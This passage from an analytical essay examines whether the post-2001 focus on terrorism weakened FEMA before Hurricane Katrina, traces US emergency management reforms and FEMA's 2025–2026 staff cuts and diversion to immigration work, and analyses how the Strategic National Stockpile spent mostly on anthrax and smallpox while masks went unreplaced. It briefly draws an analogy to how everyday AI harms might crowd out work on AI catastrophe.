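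## Hurricane Katrina and the dispute over what had failed, 2005–2006

Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005, about a month after GAO published its audit. A storm surge destroyed towns along the Mississippi coast, and the levees protecting New Orleans failed, flooding the city. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, in *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), put the death toll at more than 1,500. Tens of thousands of people went without essentials for almost a week.

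Federal help came late, and some of it never arrived. Thousands of people waited for days at the New Orleans convention centre without food or water. On the Thursday after the storm, FEMA's director, Michael Brown, said on television that the federal government had learned about them only that day. FEMA also spent more than $100 million hauling ice across the country in 4,000 lorries, but most of the ice was still undelivered in October, according to Perrow.

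Critics soon blamed the poor response to Katrina on the government's focus on terrorism since 2001. That charge holds only if money or attention moved away from hurricanes, this shift made FEMA worse at handling them, and FEMA's decline made the response worse. The evidence is strongest that FEMA declined and weakest on how much that decline affected the response.

### The warnings before the storm

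FEMA's own staff had complained for at least a year before Katrina. In June 2004 the officers who lead its work at disaster sites told Brown that the national response teams had "zero funding for training, exercises, or team equipment". Perrow also cites a union survey of 84 employees, a small sample from an agency of about 2,500, in which 80 per cent said FEMA had become a poorer agency and 60 per cent said they would leave for the same pay elsewhere.

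In January 2005 the sociologist Kathleen Tierney, who directed the Natural Hazards Center at the University of Colorado, described the same trend at a conference in Japan. She argued in *Recent Developments in U.S. Homeland Security Policies and Their Implications* (Tierney, 2005) that preparing for natural disasters had become much less important in public policy, and that police and military agencies had taken influence from emergency managers.

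Brown made a similar complaint in a March memo to Michael Chertoff, the new secretary of homeland security. According to *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House committee's report on the response to Katrina, Brown wrote that transfers out of FEMA had split one all-hazards mission into "two artificially separate preparedness categories of terrorism and natural disasters".

In April, Dave Liebersbach testified to a House subcommittee as president of the National Emergency Management Association, which represents state emergency directors. He said FEMA had coped with the 2004 hurricanes because of programmes from earlier years, but if a similar season came five years later, "we will fail the way we are going".

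Chertoff announced in July that a new directorate would take over FEMA's remaining preparedness work. The state directors protested to Congress on July 27 about a "total lack of focus on natural-hazards preparedness". According to History News Network's *Desert, Storm*, Liebersbach and several colleagues told Chertoff in person about two weeks before Katrina that the department was weakening emergency management.

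These warnings are stronger evidence than complaints made after Katrina, because nobody could have shaped them to fit the disaster. But state directors also stood to gain if money and authority returned to FEMA. Liebersbach forecast failure in five years, which suggests that even a leading critic did not think FEMA had already collapsed.

### A retreat from all-hazards practice

After the storm, Tierney made the charge more bluntly in *The Red Pill*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. She wrote that the department claimed to follow an all-hazards approach while terrorism dominated its programmes. She added that officials had included the hurricane and earthquake in their list of planning scenarios only after a small group of senior colleagues kept pressing for them. In testimony to Congress, Tierney (2007) described "a retreat from" all-hazards management towards planning for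 one hazard.

Tierney, Brown and the state directors blamed the government for abandoning all-hazards practice, not the practice itself. If they were right, Katrina is poor evidence that putting several threats on one agenda causes neglect, but good evidence that an official all-hazards label does little to prevent neglect.

Chertoff rejected what he called an "attempt to drive a wedge" between terrorism and natural disasters, according to The New York Sun's *Chertoff Defends DHS's Dual Role*. He could also appeal to the all-hazards principle, because his new directorate would prepare for every kind of threat. His critics cared more about keeping preparation and response together, so that the people who wrote the plans would also carry them out.

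Perrow was struck by how rigidly officials had behaved. Evacuation flights waited while officials searched for the more than 50 air marshals required by security rules adopted after September 11. Screeners confiscated evacuees' tinned rations in case the tins held explosives. Perrow argued that a merely overwhelmed organisation would not have behaved like this, and suggested that demoralised staff were following the rules strictly to protect their careers. He knew of no research supporting this explanation, and in October 2005 he still considered the causes of the failure unclear. Counter-terrorism rules did slow the evacuation at the airport, but they would have done so even if FEMA had been in excellent condition.

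The exercises planned before Katrina seemed to show how far attention had shifted. *Was FEMA ready for a disaster like Katrina?*, by Lisa Myers of NBC News, cited a July 2004 government document that listed 222 upcoming exercises. Only two involved hurricanes, and an NBC analyst said both combined the hurricane with a terrorist attack. PBS (2006) later gave the same count.

The figure probably exaggerates the neglect. That same month FEMA paid for a large exercise simulating a hurricane in New Orleans, with no terrorist attack, so the list apparently left out some of its hurricane work. Alabama officials complained that federal rules made them build almost all of their roughly 50 exercises a year around terrorism. Those exercises were also useful practice for storms, because much of the response to an attack and a storm is the same, but few bombing exercises would have taught officials how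 to evacuate 100,000 people who had no cars from a flooded city.

### The unfinished plan for New Orleans

*Hurricane Pam*, the Senate report's chapter on the July 2004 exercise of that name, traces the idea to 1998, when Hurricane Georges narrowly missed New Orleans. Louisiana officials asked FEMA in August 2000 to pay for a plan to deal with a direct hit, and FEMA did not respond at the time. Work began in late 2001 but stopped and started for a year. The causes included budget problems, the reassignment of FEMA staff to homeland security, trouble over a subcontract and disagreement about what the plan should cover. The focus on terrorism explains some of the delay, but its first year came before September 11.

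FEMA found money for the exercise in 2004. More than 300 officials spent a week working through what would happen if a slow Category 3 hurricane struck the city. In the scenario, 67,000 people died, 200,000 to 300,000 needed evacuation after the storm, and hospital generators ran out of fuel. The participants drafted plans for rescue, shelter and medical care. To cut costs, the organisers had left out pre-storm evacuation, which other studies and plans already covered.

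The planners expected to finish the plan at later workshops. FEMA postponed one in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. A workshop on transport did not meet until late July 2005, when participants judged that planning for the buses was less than 10 per cent done. Their timetable called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before landfall. New Orleans had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. FEMA's contractor delivered a draft transport plan on August 27, two days before Katrina struck, and no level of government had arranged the buses.

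The finished parts of the plan helped. Rescue crews followed it when they carried thousands of people to dry ground, and medical staff set up two of the three screening centres it proposed. The clearest link between unfinished preparation and suffering after the storm was the lack of onward transport, which left many of those rescued waiting for days without food or water.

Pam also offers the best case for dilution, because officials had an estimate of the danger before the storm. If, for illustration, the yearly chance of such a hurricane was one in a hundred, Pam's forecast would imply 670 expected deaths a year, or 67 if the forecast was ten times too high. FEMA had committed about $1.5 million to the exercise by late August 2005. Given such a risk, a delay over $15,000 is very hard to defend, though the Senate committee pointed out that Louisiana could have considered paying the bill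 itself.

### Levees, local decisions and leadership

Tierney criticized the department but told Congress that the levee failures caused most of the deaths. According to the Hoover Institution history, poor planning and botched contract work had left some sections of the levees badly built. FEMA did not build the levees, and a stronger FEMA could not have kept the water out once they broke. It could only have helped people escape sooner and survive the following days.

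State and local officials also made serious mistakes. New Orleans ordered its evacuation late and did not provide for its poorest residents, although a study FEMA published in 2002 had warned that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport. Most of the roughly 900 people who died in the city were elderly. In one nursing home, staff ignored the evacuation plan and then fled, leaving 34 patients to drown.

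Federal terrorism policy affected the city's equipment, though it had little to do with that nursing home. Terry Ebbert, who ran homeland security for New Orleans, had asked for federal grant money to buy inexpensive aluminium boats so that police and fire crews could rescue people from floods, and was refused. A former head of the grant office replied to such complaints that the rules allowed dual use. The refusal suggests that dual use was not always allowed in practice, although nobody can say how many people a few more boats would have saved.

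Weak leadership is a third explanation. Brown was a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association for about ten years before joining FEMA. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, another chapter of the Senate report, found that he and most of his front office had little or no emergency management experience. Leo Bosner, a FEMA specialist, told NPR's *FEMA Official Says Agency Heads Ignored Warnings* (2005) that Brown, Chertoff and other leaders received emails about the danger to New Orleans days before landfall and did little. Bosner later told PBS that FEMA had gone through its usual hurricane preparations while he and his colleagues wondered why nobody was treating the storm as a real emergency.

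Like FEMA, the Coast Guard had joined the Department of Homeland Security, yet it had well-practised hurricane plans and sent help without waiting for requests. Its success shows that an agency inside a department focused on terrorism could still prepare well for a hurricane. But the Coast Guard had its own boats, aircraft and crews, while FEMA mostly coordinated other organisations, so comparing the two can't show how much of FEMA's failure was due to its leadership and how much to its lack of resources.

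### A storm too large for the existing system

Chertoff (2006) began his defence with the size of the storm, telling the Senate committee that any discussion of Katrina had to start with the "sheer magnitude of the challenge". Tierney agreed that Katrina would have posed almost insurmountable problems in the first few days, however well prepared the agencies were. The House committee found that in some respects FEMA had done more than in any earlier disaster, and that its response might have succeeded in a less catastrophic one.

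James Carafano and Richard Weitz developed this argument in *The Truth About FEMA*, a Heritage Foundation report of December 2005. In most disasters, local crews handle the first hours and days, and federal help arrives later. In a catastrophe, local resources run out at once, and the federal government has to deliver huge amounts of help within hours. Carafano and Weitz argued that FEMA had never been able to do this, even in the 1990s. Scott Wells, FEMA's deputy coordinator in Louisiana, made a similar point: "there is no investment in response operations for a catastrophic disaster".

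Carafano and Weitz blamed the way Congress had spent grant money since 2001. Congress had spread it across every state to improve the response to ordinary-sized emergencies, and had done little to build a national capacity for the largest ones. Some equipment bought with the grants ended up under water in New Orleans fire stations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate's Katrina Report Draft* repeated the complaint, arguing that federal money should have gone first to tasks only the federal government could do.

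Tierney thought that a feared threat had crowded out more familiar ones, whereas Carafano and Weitz thought that ordinary emergencies had crowded out catastrophes, whether natural or deliberate. Their argument is the closer precedent for the worry that everyday AI harms will crowd out work on AI catastrophe.

Perrow found the storm's size a persuasive but insufficient explanation, because so many of the failures were basic. Even an agency too small to evacuate a city could be expected to know where its ice supplies were.

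### Did money move away from hurricanes?

Most of the new grant money for states and cities went to terrorism preparedness, but all-hazards grants also grew between 2001 and 2005. Carafano and Weitz used that growth to argue that the department had not neglected natural disasters. The Hoover Institution history likewise concluded that the focus on terrorism had not taken money away from natural disasters. But it found that the focus had complicated preparation for them, because local officials were busy writing plans for attacks and in many cases failed to improve their plans for storms.

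Brown testified that FEMA had lost $77.9 million, or 14.8 per cent of its discretionary budget, between fiscal 2003 and 2005. The department's finance chief conceded a cut of only $25 million to the agency's base and said that much of the rest was unspent or had moved to other offices along with the functions it funded. The department gave the House committee a list of transfers and reductions totalling $169.5 million in fiscal 2003 and 2004, which the table groups by purpose.

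| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting and running the new department | $82.0m | 48% |
| Terrorism preparedness and transport security offices | $44.1m | 26% |
| Audits and investigations of disaster relief | $43.4m | 26% |

Only about a quarter of the money that left FEMA went to offices focused on terrorism or security, and most of that quarter paid for work that FEMA no longer did. Nearly half went to the new department's start-up and running costs. Congress created the department because of terrorism, so FEMA bore part of the cost of that policy, but mostly through administrative charges.

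The Senate committee documented that the department also refused FEMA's requests for new money. FEMA asked for $100 million for catastrophic planning in fiscal 2004. For fiscal 2005 it asked for $20 million to plan housing after a catastrophe and $80 million for its national response teams. The inference that FEMA would have received the money if the government had worried less about terrorism calls for caution, because FEMA did not answer Louisiana's request in 2000, before the September 11 attacks.

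Some of the federal retreat from natural-disaster work began before the September 11 attacks. The administration announced the end of Project Impact, Witt's main mitigation programme, in February 2001. That May, FEMA's new director, Joe Allbaugh, told Congress that many people feared disaster aid had become "an oversized entitlement program" and that states should take the lead again. The administration wanted a smaller federal role in disasters regardless of whether terrorism was a priority.

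### Did FEMA become worse at handling hurricanes?

The best evidence of decline is what happened to the national emergency response teams, which set up a joint command with state officials and directed federal work at disasters. After September 11, each team had about 125 to 175 members and held several major exercises. By the time of Katrina, each had about 25, and money for training had run out. The team that FEMA sent to New Orleans was newly formed, lacked equipment and had never trained together.

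FEMA was also short of permanent staff when Katrina struck, with about 500 vacancies and acting directors in eight of its ten regions. The directors of its preparedness, response and recovery divisions had all left since 2003. FEMA's acting operations chief, Ken Burris, said the agency could not afford to fill vacancies because of the department's charges. But many long-serving employees were also reaching retirement age, so the merger does not explain every departure.

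Other weaknesses were older. Twelve studies since 1992 had found problems with the reservists who make up most of FEMA's workforce in a disaster. Urban search and rescue, however, improved after 2001. The teams had previously relied on hand-me-down equipment and rented lorries, and Congress gave them money for vehicles in 2004. They still could not rescue people from water, which mattered a great deal in New Orleans.

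Carafano and Weitz doubted that FEMA had declined much, because the speed of its response drew little criticism in the hurricane seasons of 2003 and 2004. Perrow suggested that the 2004 storms were too small to expose the problem, or that FEMA had tried harder in Florida because the state was politically important. FEMA officials found enough problems in 2004 to start improvement projects in seven areas in January 2005. Proposals for four of them were due at the White House budget office on August 26, three days before Katrina hit the Gulf Coast.

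The two congressional investigations disagreed about how much the reorganisation was to blame. The House committee reported that many emergency managers traced the decline to moving preparedness work out of FEMA. The Senate committee called that move a mistake but found "no evidence" that the merger itself was the problem, and blamed later decisions by the department's leaders. It recommended dissolving FEMA, as American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee* reported, but keeping its functions in the department, because separate systems for attacks and natural disasters would duplicate work. The Congressional Research Service's finding that FEMA's directorate ran fewer programmes than Congress had authorised supports part of this account.

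### How much difference did the decline make?

The House committee concluded that shortages of staff, training and organisation made FEMA's poor performance in a disaster of this size "all but inevitable". Officials in the field agreed that the shortages hampered the response. Wells said that FEMA's advance team in Louisiana could do perhaps half the work needed for a day shift. In Mississippi, William Carwile, who led the federal response there, borrowed staff from the Forest Service and city fire departments but never had enough people.

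Carwile was also lucky that many of his colleagues had served with him on a national team in earlier years, when FEMA still paid for regular exercises. He believed that trained teams would have made some difference elsewhere. The team in Louisiana was new, but a worse response there than in Mississippi does not show how much the missing training mattered, because Louisiana also had a flooded city to evacuate.

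The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the critics' charge. FEMA's response teams had shrunk and its staff were overstretched, and both problems slowed its aid. The number of lives a stronger FEMA would have saved is much less certain, because the levee failures and the late evacuation had put many people in danger before most federal help could reach them.

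## US emergency management from the 2006 reform to 2026

Congress responded to Katrina with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which President Bush signed in October 2006. The law kept FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security but reversed many of the department's changes to it. The following spring, FEMA regained most of the preparedness work it had lost and took over the grants to states and cities. This put preparation and response in one agency, as state emergency directors had wanted.

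The law also gave FEMA its own mission. According to FEMA's *Office of the Administrator*, the administrator must protect the nation "from all hazards" through a "risk-based, comprehensive emergency management system" of preparedness, protection, response, recovery and mitigation. Congress listed natural disasters first in this mission, although it had put terrorism first in the department's mission in 2002. After Michael Brown's tenure as FEMA director, Congress required the administrator to have knowledge of emergency management and at least five years of executive experience.

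Other clauses protected FEMA from the department. Congress made the agency a distinct entity and took away the secretary's general power to reorganise it. The secretary may not "substantially or significantly" reduce its ability to do its work. The department also may not divert any FEMA asset, function or mission to the "principal and continuing use" of another component, except through staff assignments that leave FEMA's capability intact. In *Stretched Thin* (2026), House Transportation Committee Democrats accuse the department of breaking the rule on diversion, and much of their case depends on how one reads the exception for staff assignments.

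### States choose their own worst cases

In March 2011 President Barack Obama replaced Bush's Directive 8 with Presidential Policy Directive 8. It called for preparing for the threats that pose the greatest risk to the country, including terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic natural disasters. The department then replaced its target capabilities, which numbered 37 by 2007, with 31 "core capabilities", later 32. The *National Response Framework* lists 15 for response, including public warning, transport, mass care, search and rescue, and care of the dead. All of these are useful after many kinds of disaster, much as GAO had found in 2005.

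The larger change was that states began choosing the threats they planned for. The old list of capabilities came from federal scenarios, most of them attacks. Under the newer system, each state must complete a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment to receive the main preparedness grants. The state first lists the plausible threats that would strain it most. It then describes a specific event of each kind and estimates the effects, such as how many people would need shelter. Finally, it sets a target for each capability, and every year it reports how far short it falls.

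Suppose a coastal state expects a hurricane to leave 60,000 people in need of shelter and a chemical explosion to leave 5,000. It sets its target at 60,000. If it can shelter 35,000 today, it reports a gap of 25,000. Meeting the target would also prepare it for the explosion, so it counts the shared capacity once, as an all-hazards planner would want.

This answers the complaint that Washington made Gulf Coast states plan for bombs, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget. The targets are based on the most demanding plausible event, whether the state expects it every ten years or every five hundred, so a state can learn that it is short of both shelter beds and bomb technicians without learning which shortage would cause more deaths. States also grade themselves, and a state hoping for more money has some reason to report large gaps.

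### Did the grants follow?

Congress continued to fund terrorism preparedness separately from general emergency management. In 2007 it told the Department of Homeland Security to divide the main terrorism grants chiefly by the risk of terrorism, with a minimum for every state. It also wrote into law that the grants could be used to prepare for other hazards, provided that the spending also built capacity against terrorism.

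The table compares the main terrorism grants with the Emergency Management Performance Grants, which support state and local emergency management offices. The terrorism column combines the state and urban grants and, for 2005, the separate police programme. It leaves out grants for firefighters, ports, transport and border policing.

| Fiscal year | Terrorism grants | Performance grants | Performance grants' share of the two |
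|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2005 | $2,385m | $180m | 7% |
| 2010 | $1,675m | $330m | 16% |
| 2012 | $784m | $340m | 30% |
| 2025 | $927m | $320m | 26% |

The all-hazards share rose a great deal, mostly because the terrorism grants shrank. Between 2005 and 2025, the terrorism grants fell by 61 per cent and the performance grants grew by 78 per cent. Prices rose by nearly two-thirds over the same period, so the performance grants buy only slightly more than they did before Katrina. If the terrorism grants had stayed at their 2005 level, the performance grants' share would have reached only about 12 per cent.

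The timing also makes it hard to credit the reform with the whole change. The performance grants grew in the first years after 2006, but terrorism money fell most steeply between 2010 and 2012, when Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. A decade without another attack on the scale of September 11 probably made the terrorism grants easier to cut. There is therefore little evidence that the capture critics complained of in 2005 eased because anyone had compared the risks and moved the money accordingly. Terrorism grants were still almost three times as large as the performance grants in 2025.

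Information for fiscal 2026 is less complete. EMS1's *FEMA announces $420M in grants for emergency management* (2026) reported a June announcement covering both emergency operations centres and response capabilities. The $420 million is therefore not directly comparable with the previous year's $320 million in performance grants, and it does not show that performance grants' share rose.

Campbell and Louis-Charles argue in *Escaping the Security Trap* that a security framework inherited from civil defence still shapes the priorities of emergency management. That framework emphasises keeping government running and protecting critical infrastructure, whereas they want emergency managers to put human welfare and the reduction of disaster risk first. The grant figures don't show whether they are right, because a security outlook can also affect how an office spends all-hazards money.

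### FEMA shrinks, and states face more of the work

FEMA's survival came into question in January 2025, when President Donald Trump suggested dissolving the agency in its current form and set up a FEMA Review Council to recommend changes. The administration fired FEMA's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, in May 2025, after he told Congress that eliminating the agency would not be in the public's interest.

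The council issued its final report on May 7, 2026. Its proposals would significantly alter FEMA's disaster assistance and mitigation grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). FEDagent's *FEMA Shake-Up* described the aim as a leaner, less centralized agency. Separate bills in Congress ranged from making FEMA an independent cabinet-level agency to abolishing it and sending states block grants.

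By then the administration had backed away from abolishing FEMA. Trump nominated Hamilton to run the agency permanently, and FEMA (2026) announced that he had taken office on August 7. David Richardson, who had tried to shrink the agency drastically in 2025, told Hersher (2026) that the administration had abandoned the goal of eliminating it. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under Obama, told Government Executive (2026) that the agency was filling jobs and restoring programmes "that got cut during the purge".

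The plan to give states more of the work remained. FEMA's director had made a similar case in May 2001, months before terrorism became the priority, so this pressure on the agency does not depend on which threat has priority. But states differ widely in how much they could take on. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026) cites a survey in which the federal share of state emergency agencies' budgets ranged from zero to 99.4 per cent. Wyoming had 22 full-time employees in emergency management and homeland security, and California had 1,878. Across the country, 1,191 of 8,612 full-time state posts were vacant in fiscal 2025, and 16 states reported layoffs or hiring freezes.

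If federal money disappeared, a state that depends on it for nearly all of its emergency budget would lose its general planners first, because the performance grants fund many of their salaries. The administration also cut some federal work that might have eased the transfer. In September 2025, FEMA closed its Individual and Community Preparedness Division, which helped the public prepare for disasters such as floods and hurricanes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026).

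### FEMA staff at work on immigration

The administration tested the 2006 protections most severely when it made immigration enforcement the department's top priority. Starting in August 2025, the department assigned FEMA staff to support Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection. *Stretched Thin*, which Democratic staff on a House subcommittee published in July 2026, is the fullest account of these assignments. It is partisan and relies heavily on anonymous witnesses, but it also quotes FEMA's written answers to GAO, which are harder to dismiss.

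FEMA told GAO that the volunteers' duties included "operational planning support for executing arrests, raids, and patrols". The volunteers also helped move detainees from arrest to deportation. FEMA counted 41 of its own staff among the volunteers, and 25 were still deployed when it replied. Separately, FEMA lent ICE 125 people from its security and personnel offices between August and October 2025, in the middle of hurricane season, to help recruit and vet new officers. Some returned in January 2026, and others had their assignments extended to May.

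FEMA answered that it had followed standard procedure and federal personnel guidance. The Democrats object that many assignments lasted more than 120 days, and some more than 200. They also report that FEMA used staff paid from the Disaster Relief Fund, which the law reserves for disaster work. A former employee told them that FEMA offered these staff automatic contract renewals if they volunteered, while it was refusing most renewals.

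FEMA lost far more capacity to job cuts, resignations and a hiring freeze that lasted until May 2026 than to these loans. The Democrats said staff had fallen by more than 5,000 since January 2025, although an internal document they cite accounts for only about 3,600 in three categories. One witness estimated that as many as 110 FEMA employees supported the immigration mission, well above FEMA's own count. With the 125 on loan to ICE, the total is at most 235, less than 5 per cent of the Democrats' figure.

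Whatever the cause, FEMA was short of staff, with 91 of the 257 field leaders and 351 of the 1,631 mitigation specialists it wanted. These figures compare staffing with a target, so they do not show how many people FEMA had before. Frank (2026), in *Trump appointee raised alarm about FEMA’s ‘increased operational risk’*, reported that Victoria Barton, a senior official in the administration, was also concerned and had urged colleagues early in 2026 to relieve "workforce strain".

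Some of the damage the Democrats describe has little to do with immigration. They emphasize the Texas floods of July 4, 2025, which killed more than 100 people, and the failure of FEMA's telephone line for survivors afterwards. The line failed a month before the main deployment began, and the Democrats themselves say the cause was that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had not renewed its contract. Another witness told them that recruiting for ICE had used up nearly all of FEMA's personnel capacity. This mattered less because FEMA was not free to hire, but it also delayed other staff business.

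A grant to Florida involved much more money. In September 2025 the department announced $608.4 million for the state's emergency management division to support immigration detention. The division was the only eligible applicant under the new programme. The sum was nearly twice what the performance grants provided for the whole country that year. FEMA had paid out about $59 million by May 2026. Noem said most of the funding for the main detention centre would come from a programme Congress had created to pay for migrants' food, shelter and transport. If so, the grant took money from services for migrants, and disaster preparedness lost little or nothing directly.

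### Why the law did not stop it

The 2006 law did not stop the department from using FEMA for the new mission. It is less certain whether the department broke the law, because it can argue that a few dozen volunteers are neither the "principal" use of the agency nor a "continuing" one. It can also cite a general power to lend employees between its offices for 120 days at a time, with renewals. The law allows assignments that do no harm, but applying that exception requires someone to measure FEMA's capability before and after, and a secretary who wants the staff has little reason to find that it has fallen. The Democrats recommend that Congress add enforceable penalties for diversion, which amounts to admitting that the present ban is hard to enforce.

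Earlier presidents had tested the same limits. The department used FEMA to help with arrivals at the southern border in 2014, 2019 and from 2021 to 2024. FEMA's incident management teams spent 502 deployment days on work outside declared disasters between 2014 and 2021, and the agency warned that this pace reduced its readiness for disasters. FEMA had done similar work before the department existed, setting up a processing centre for Cuban refugees in 1980.

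The Democrats distinguish the earlier deployments from the recent ones because the earlier ones were humanitarian and limited. The difference matters for public trust, since people may hesitate to ask for help from an agency that plans raids. It matters less for readiness, because a team caring for children at the border is as unavailable for a hurricane as a team planning arrests. The test in the 2006 clause is whether FEMA can still do its job.

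This does not quite fit the earlier pattern of capture, because immigration enforcement was never one of the hazards FEMA prepared for. FEMA's shared planners, recruiters and logistics staff were attractive to the department because they could serve almost any purpose. An office that could only distribute anthrax vaccine would have been much less useful to ICE.

### A new definition of emergency management

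In September 2026 Hamilton issued a memorandum, *We Must Return to the Basics*, that redefined emergency management as "strategic coordination of emergency services to protect life, property, and continuity of operations" (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). The new definition took effect immediately.

The older definition, in the International Association of Emergency Managers' *Principles of Emergency Management* (2007), was broader. It described emergency management as creating "the framework within which communities reduce vulnerability to hazards and cope with disasters". FEMA used nearly the same definition in its training. The document's first principle was to consider all hazards, all phases and everyone affected.

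Hamilton's wording could apply equally to a flood, an epidemic or an attack, so in that sense it is still all-hazards. But the phases it covers have changed. The definition no longer includes reducing vulnerability, and long-term recovery fits awkwardly under coordinating emergency services. Raising a house above the flood line, the kind of work James Lee Witt promoted in the 1990s, protects life and property but is not an emergency service. A narrower focus might help a depleted agency do its most urgent work well, but it would do little about disasters where acting beforehand saves the most, as with the levees in New Orleans.

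Although a memorandum cannot repeal the 2006 law, which still makes recovery and mitigation part of FEMA's mission, it can influence what the agency asks for, whom it hires and which grants it promotes. In October Hamilton told state emergency directors that states must carry more of the burden (Gerard, 2026, *FEMA Director tells state EM directors conference that they must take more*). The disaster researcher Samantha Montano pointed out in *Disasterology* (2026) that the president could end most federal help with recovery without changing any law, by refusing to sign disaster declarations. She suggested that Democrats, who won control of Congress in November 2026, could respond with separate relief bills, though they would probably still need FEMA to hand out the money.

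## Anthrax, smallpox and masks in the national medical stockpile, 1999–2019

Purchases for the federal medical stockpile are easier to match to a particular threat than FEMA's grants are, because many of the stockpile's products work against only one disease. The Strategic National Stockpile holds medical countermeasures, which are drugs, vaccines, devices and supplies that prevent or treat harm in a health emergency. Congress created it in 1999 to prepare for bioterrorism and in 2002 extended its mission to every kind of health emergency. Yet between fiscal 2015 and 2021, excluding COVID-19 relief funds, about three-quarters of the money for medical products went to products for anthrax and smallpox, and almost none went to masks.

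### A wider mission

The stockpile began as the National Pharmaceutical Stockpile, with $51 million for fiscal 1999. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran it. According to *Stockpile Responses*, a history by ASPR, the federal health department office that now runs the stockpile, its creators had in mind bioterrorism agents such as anthrax, smallpox, plague and botulism. They wanted supplies to reach any state within 12 hours of a decision to send them.

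On September 11, 2001, medical supplies from the stockpile reached New York within seven hours. That autumn, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people, and stockpile staff sent drugs and other supplies to more than 50 sites. Congress responded with a 2002 law that gave the Strategic National Stockpile its present name. The law also let the health secretary stock medical devices and supplies, and set a mission covering any "bioterrorist attack or other public health emergency" (Kuiken and Gottron, *The Strategic National Stockpile*, 2023).

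The stockpile moved to the new Department of Homeland Security soon afterwards, but the Project BioShield Act of 2004 returned it to the health department. The act also gave the government separate money to develop and buy countermeasures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Officials can use this money to buy products before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved them.

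President Bush's 2005 pandemic influenza strategy gave preparation for natural epidemics its largest boost. Congress provided emergency money, and in 2006 the stockpile bought 52 million simple facemasks and 104 million N95 respirators, fitted masks that filter out most airborne particles. That December, Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. It created the office now known as ASPR to lead preparedness in the health department, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay companies to develop countermeasures.

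Officials have used the stockpile as broadly as the law allows, but their regular purchases had a much narrower focus. They sent 3,500 beds to Louisiana and Mississippi after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, protective equipment to West Africa during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and about 31,000 Zika prevention kits in 2016.

### How a product gets in

To prepare for a deliberate attack, the secretary of homeland security first decides which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents threaten national security. The health secretary then estimates what exposure to each agent would do to the public and decides which countermeasures the country needs. Experts from several departments recommend a quantity of each, based on threat assessments and on scenarios that specify how many people would need treatment. If no suitable product exists, BARDA can pay a company to develop one, and Project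 BioShield can buy the first supply.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) describes how officials chose among products for fiscal 2015 to 2019. Each year, experts scored products on five criteria:

- how critical the product was in an emergency scenario
- how useful it was against other threats
- how well it worked
- how easy and cheap it was to maintain
- how readily people could use it

Officials used the resulting review to draw up a spending plan, which senior health officials adjusted before asking Congress for money. The process took so long that the 2016 review guided purchases for fiscal 2019.

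The second criterion rewards shared capacity, as an all-hazards planner would want. None of the five criteria covers how likely the emergency is, though. Likelihood could influence the earlier threat assessments and the recommended quantities, but the scoring did not directly compare a likely epidemic with an unlikely attack.

Every purchase also commits the stockpile to buying replacements later. Suppose experts plan to give 500,000 people three doses of a vaccine that expires after four years. The stockpile needs 1.5 million doses at the start and then has to replace an average of 375,000 a year, even if none are used.

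After the 2016 review, ASPR reorganised the expert group, partly because of concerns that it made decisions too slowly, and gave nobody responsibility for finishing the reviews due in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Officials relied instead on the 2016 recommendations and on instructions from the head of ASPR for the purchases those reviews should have guided.

### Where the money went

The government committed about $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile between fiscal 2015 and 2021, not counting COVID-19 relief. GAO found that nearly $3.5 billion of this was for anthrax and smallpox. The rest covered threats such as pandemic flu, Ebola and similar fevers, botulism, and chemical and nuclear attacks. About $6 million, or 0.1 per cent of the total, went to personal protective equipment such as masks, gloves and gowns. GAO found no purchase of protective equipment above $1 million between 2015 and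 2019. About $33 million went to ventilators in those five years.

The anthrax figure includes some drugs that also treat plague and tularaemia, so it somewhat overstates spending on anthrax alone. Smallpox products have other uses too. Officials sent smallpox vaccine to states during the 2022 mpox outbreak.

The rules on Project BioShield money explain part of the pattern. BioShield supplied $1.5 billion of the total, and officials could spend that money only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Another $477 million came from Ebola funds and $2.7 billion from the stockpile's own budget, which officials could have used for any health emergency. Even if every BioShield dollar went to anthrax and smallpox, and no Ebola money did, officials must have spent almost $2 billion of the stockpile's own budget on those two diseases. That was roughly 70 per cent of the product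 spending from that budget.

Officials were also short of money for other threats. By July 2021 the stockpile held most of the product types the experts had recommended in 2016, but less than the recommended quantity of most of them. One official told GAO that buying everything on the list would cost billions of dollars more each year. Congress usually gave the stockpile at least as much as the president had requested, so the shortage began with administrations' own budget requests.

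### The masks nobody replaced

The pandemic flu masks proved useful within three years, when H1N1 influenza spread in 2009. Hospitals ordered so many N95s that manufacturers faced a backlog of two to three years. *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain*, by Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues, reports that the stockpile sent out three-quarters of its N95s and a quarter of its facemasks. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* puts the number of N95s at 85 million.

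In mid-2009, the manufacturers' trade group called for "immediate action" to restock the masks. The group had a commercial interest, but the association of state health officials made the same recommendation in 2010. Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration rebuilt the reserve, and by March 2020 it held only about 12 million usable N95s. Officials told reporters that they had a budget of about $600 million a year and had given priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment for other diseases and disasters. Congress had paid for the original masks with emergency flu money, so replacing them would have meant cutting something else from the regular budget.

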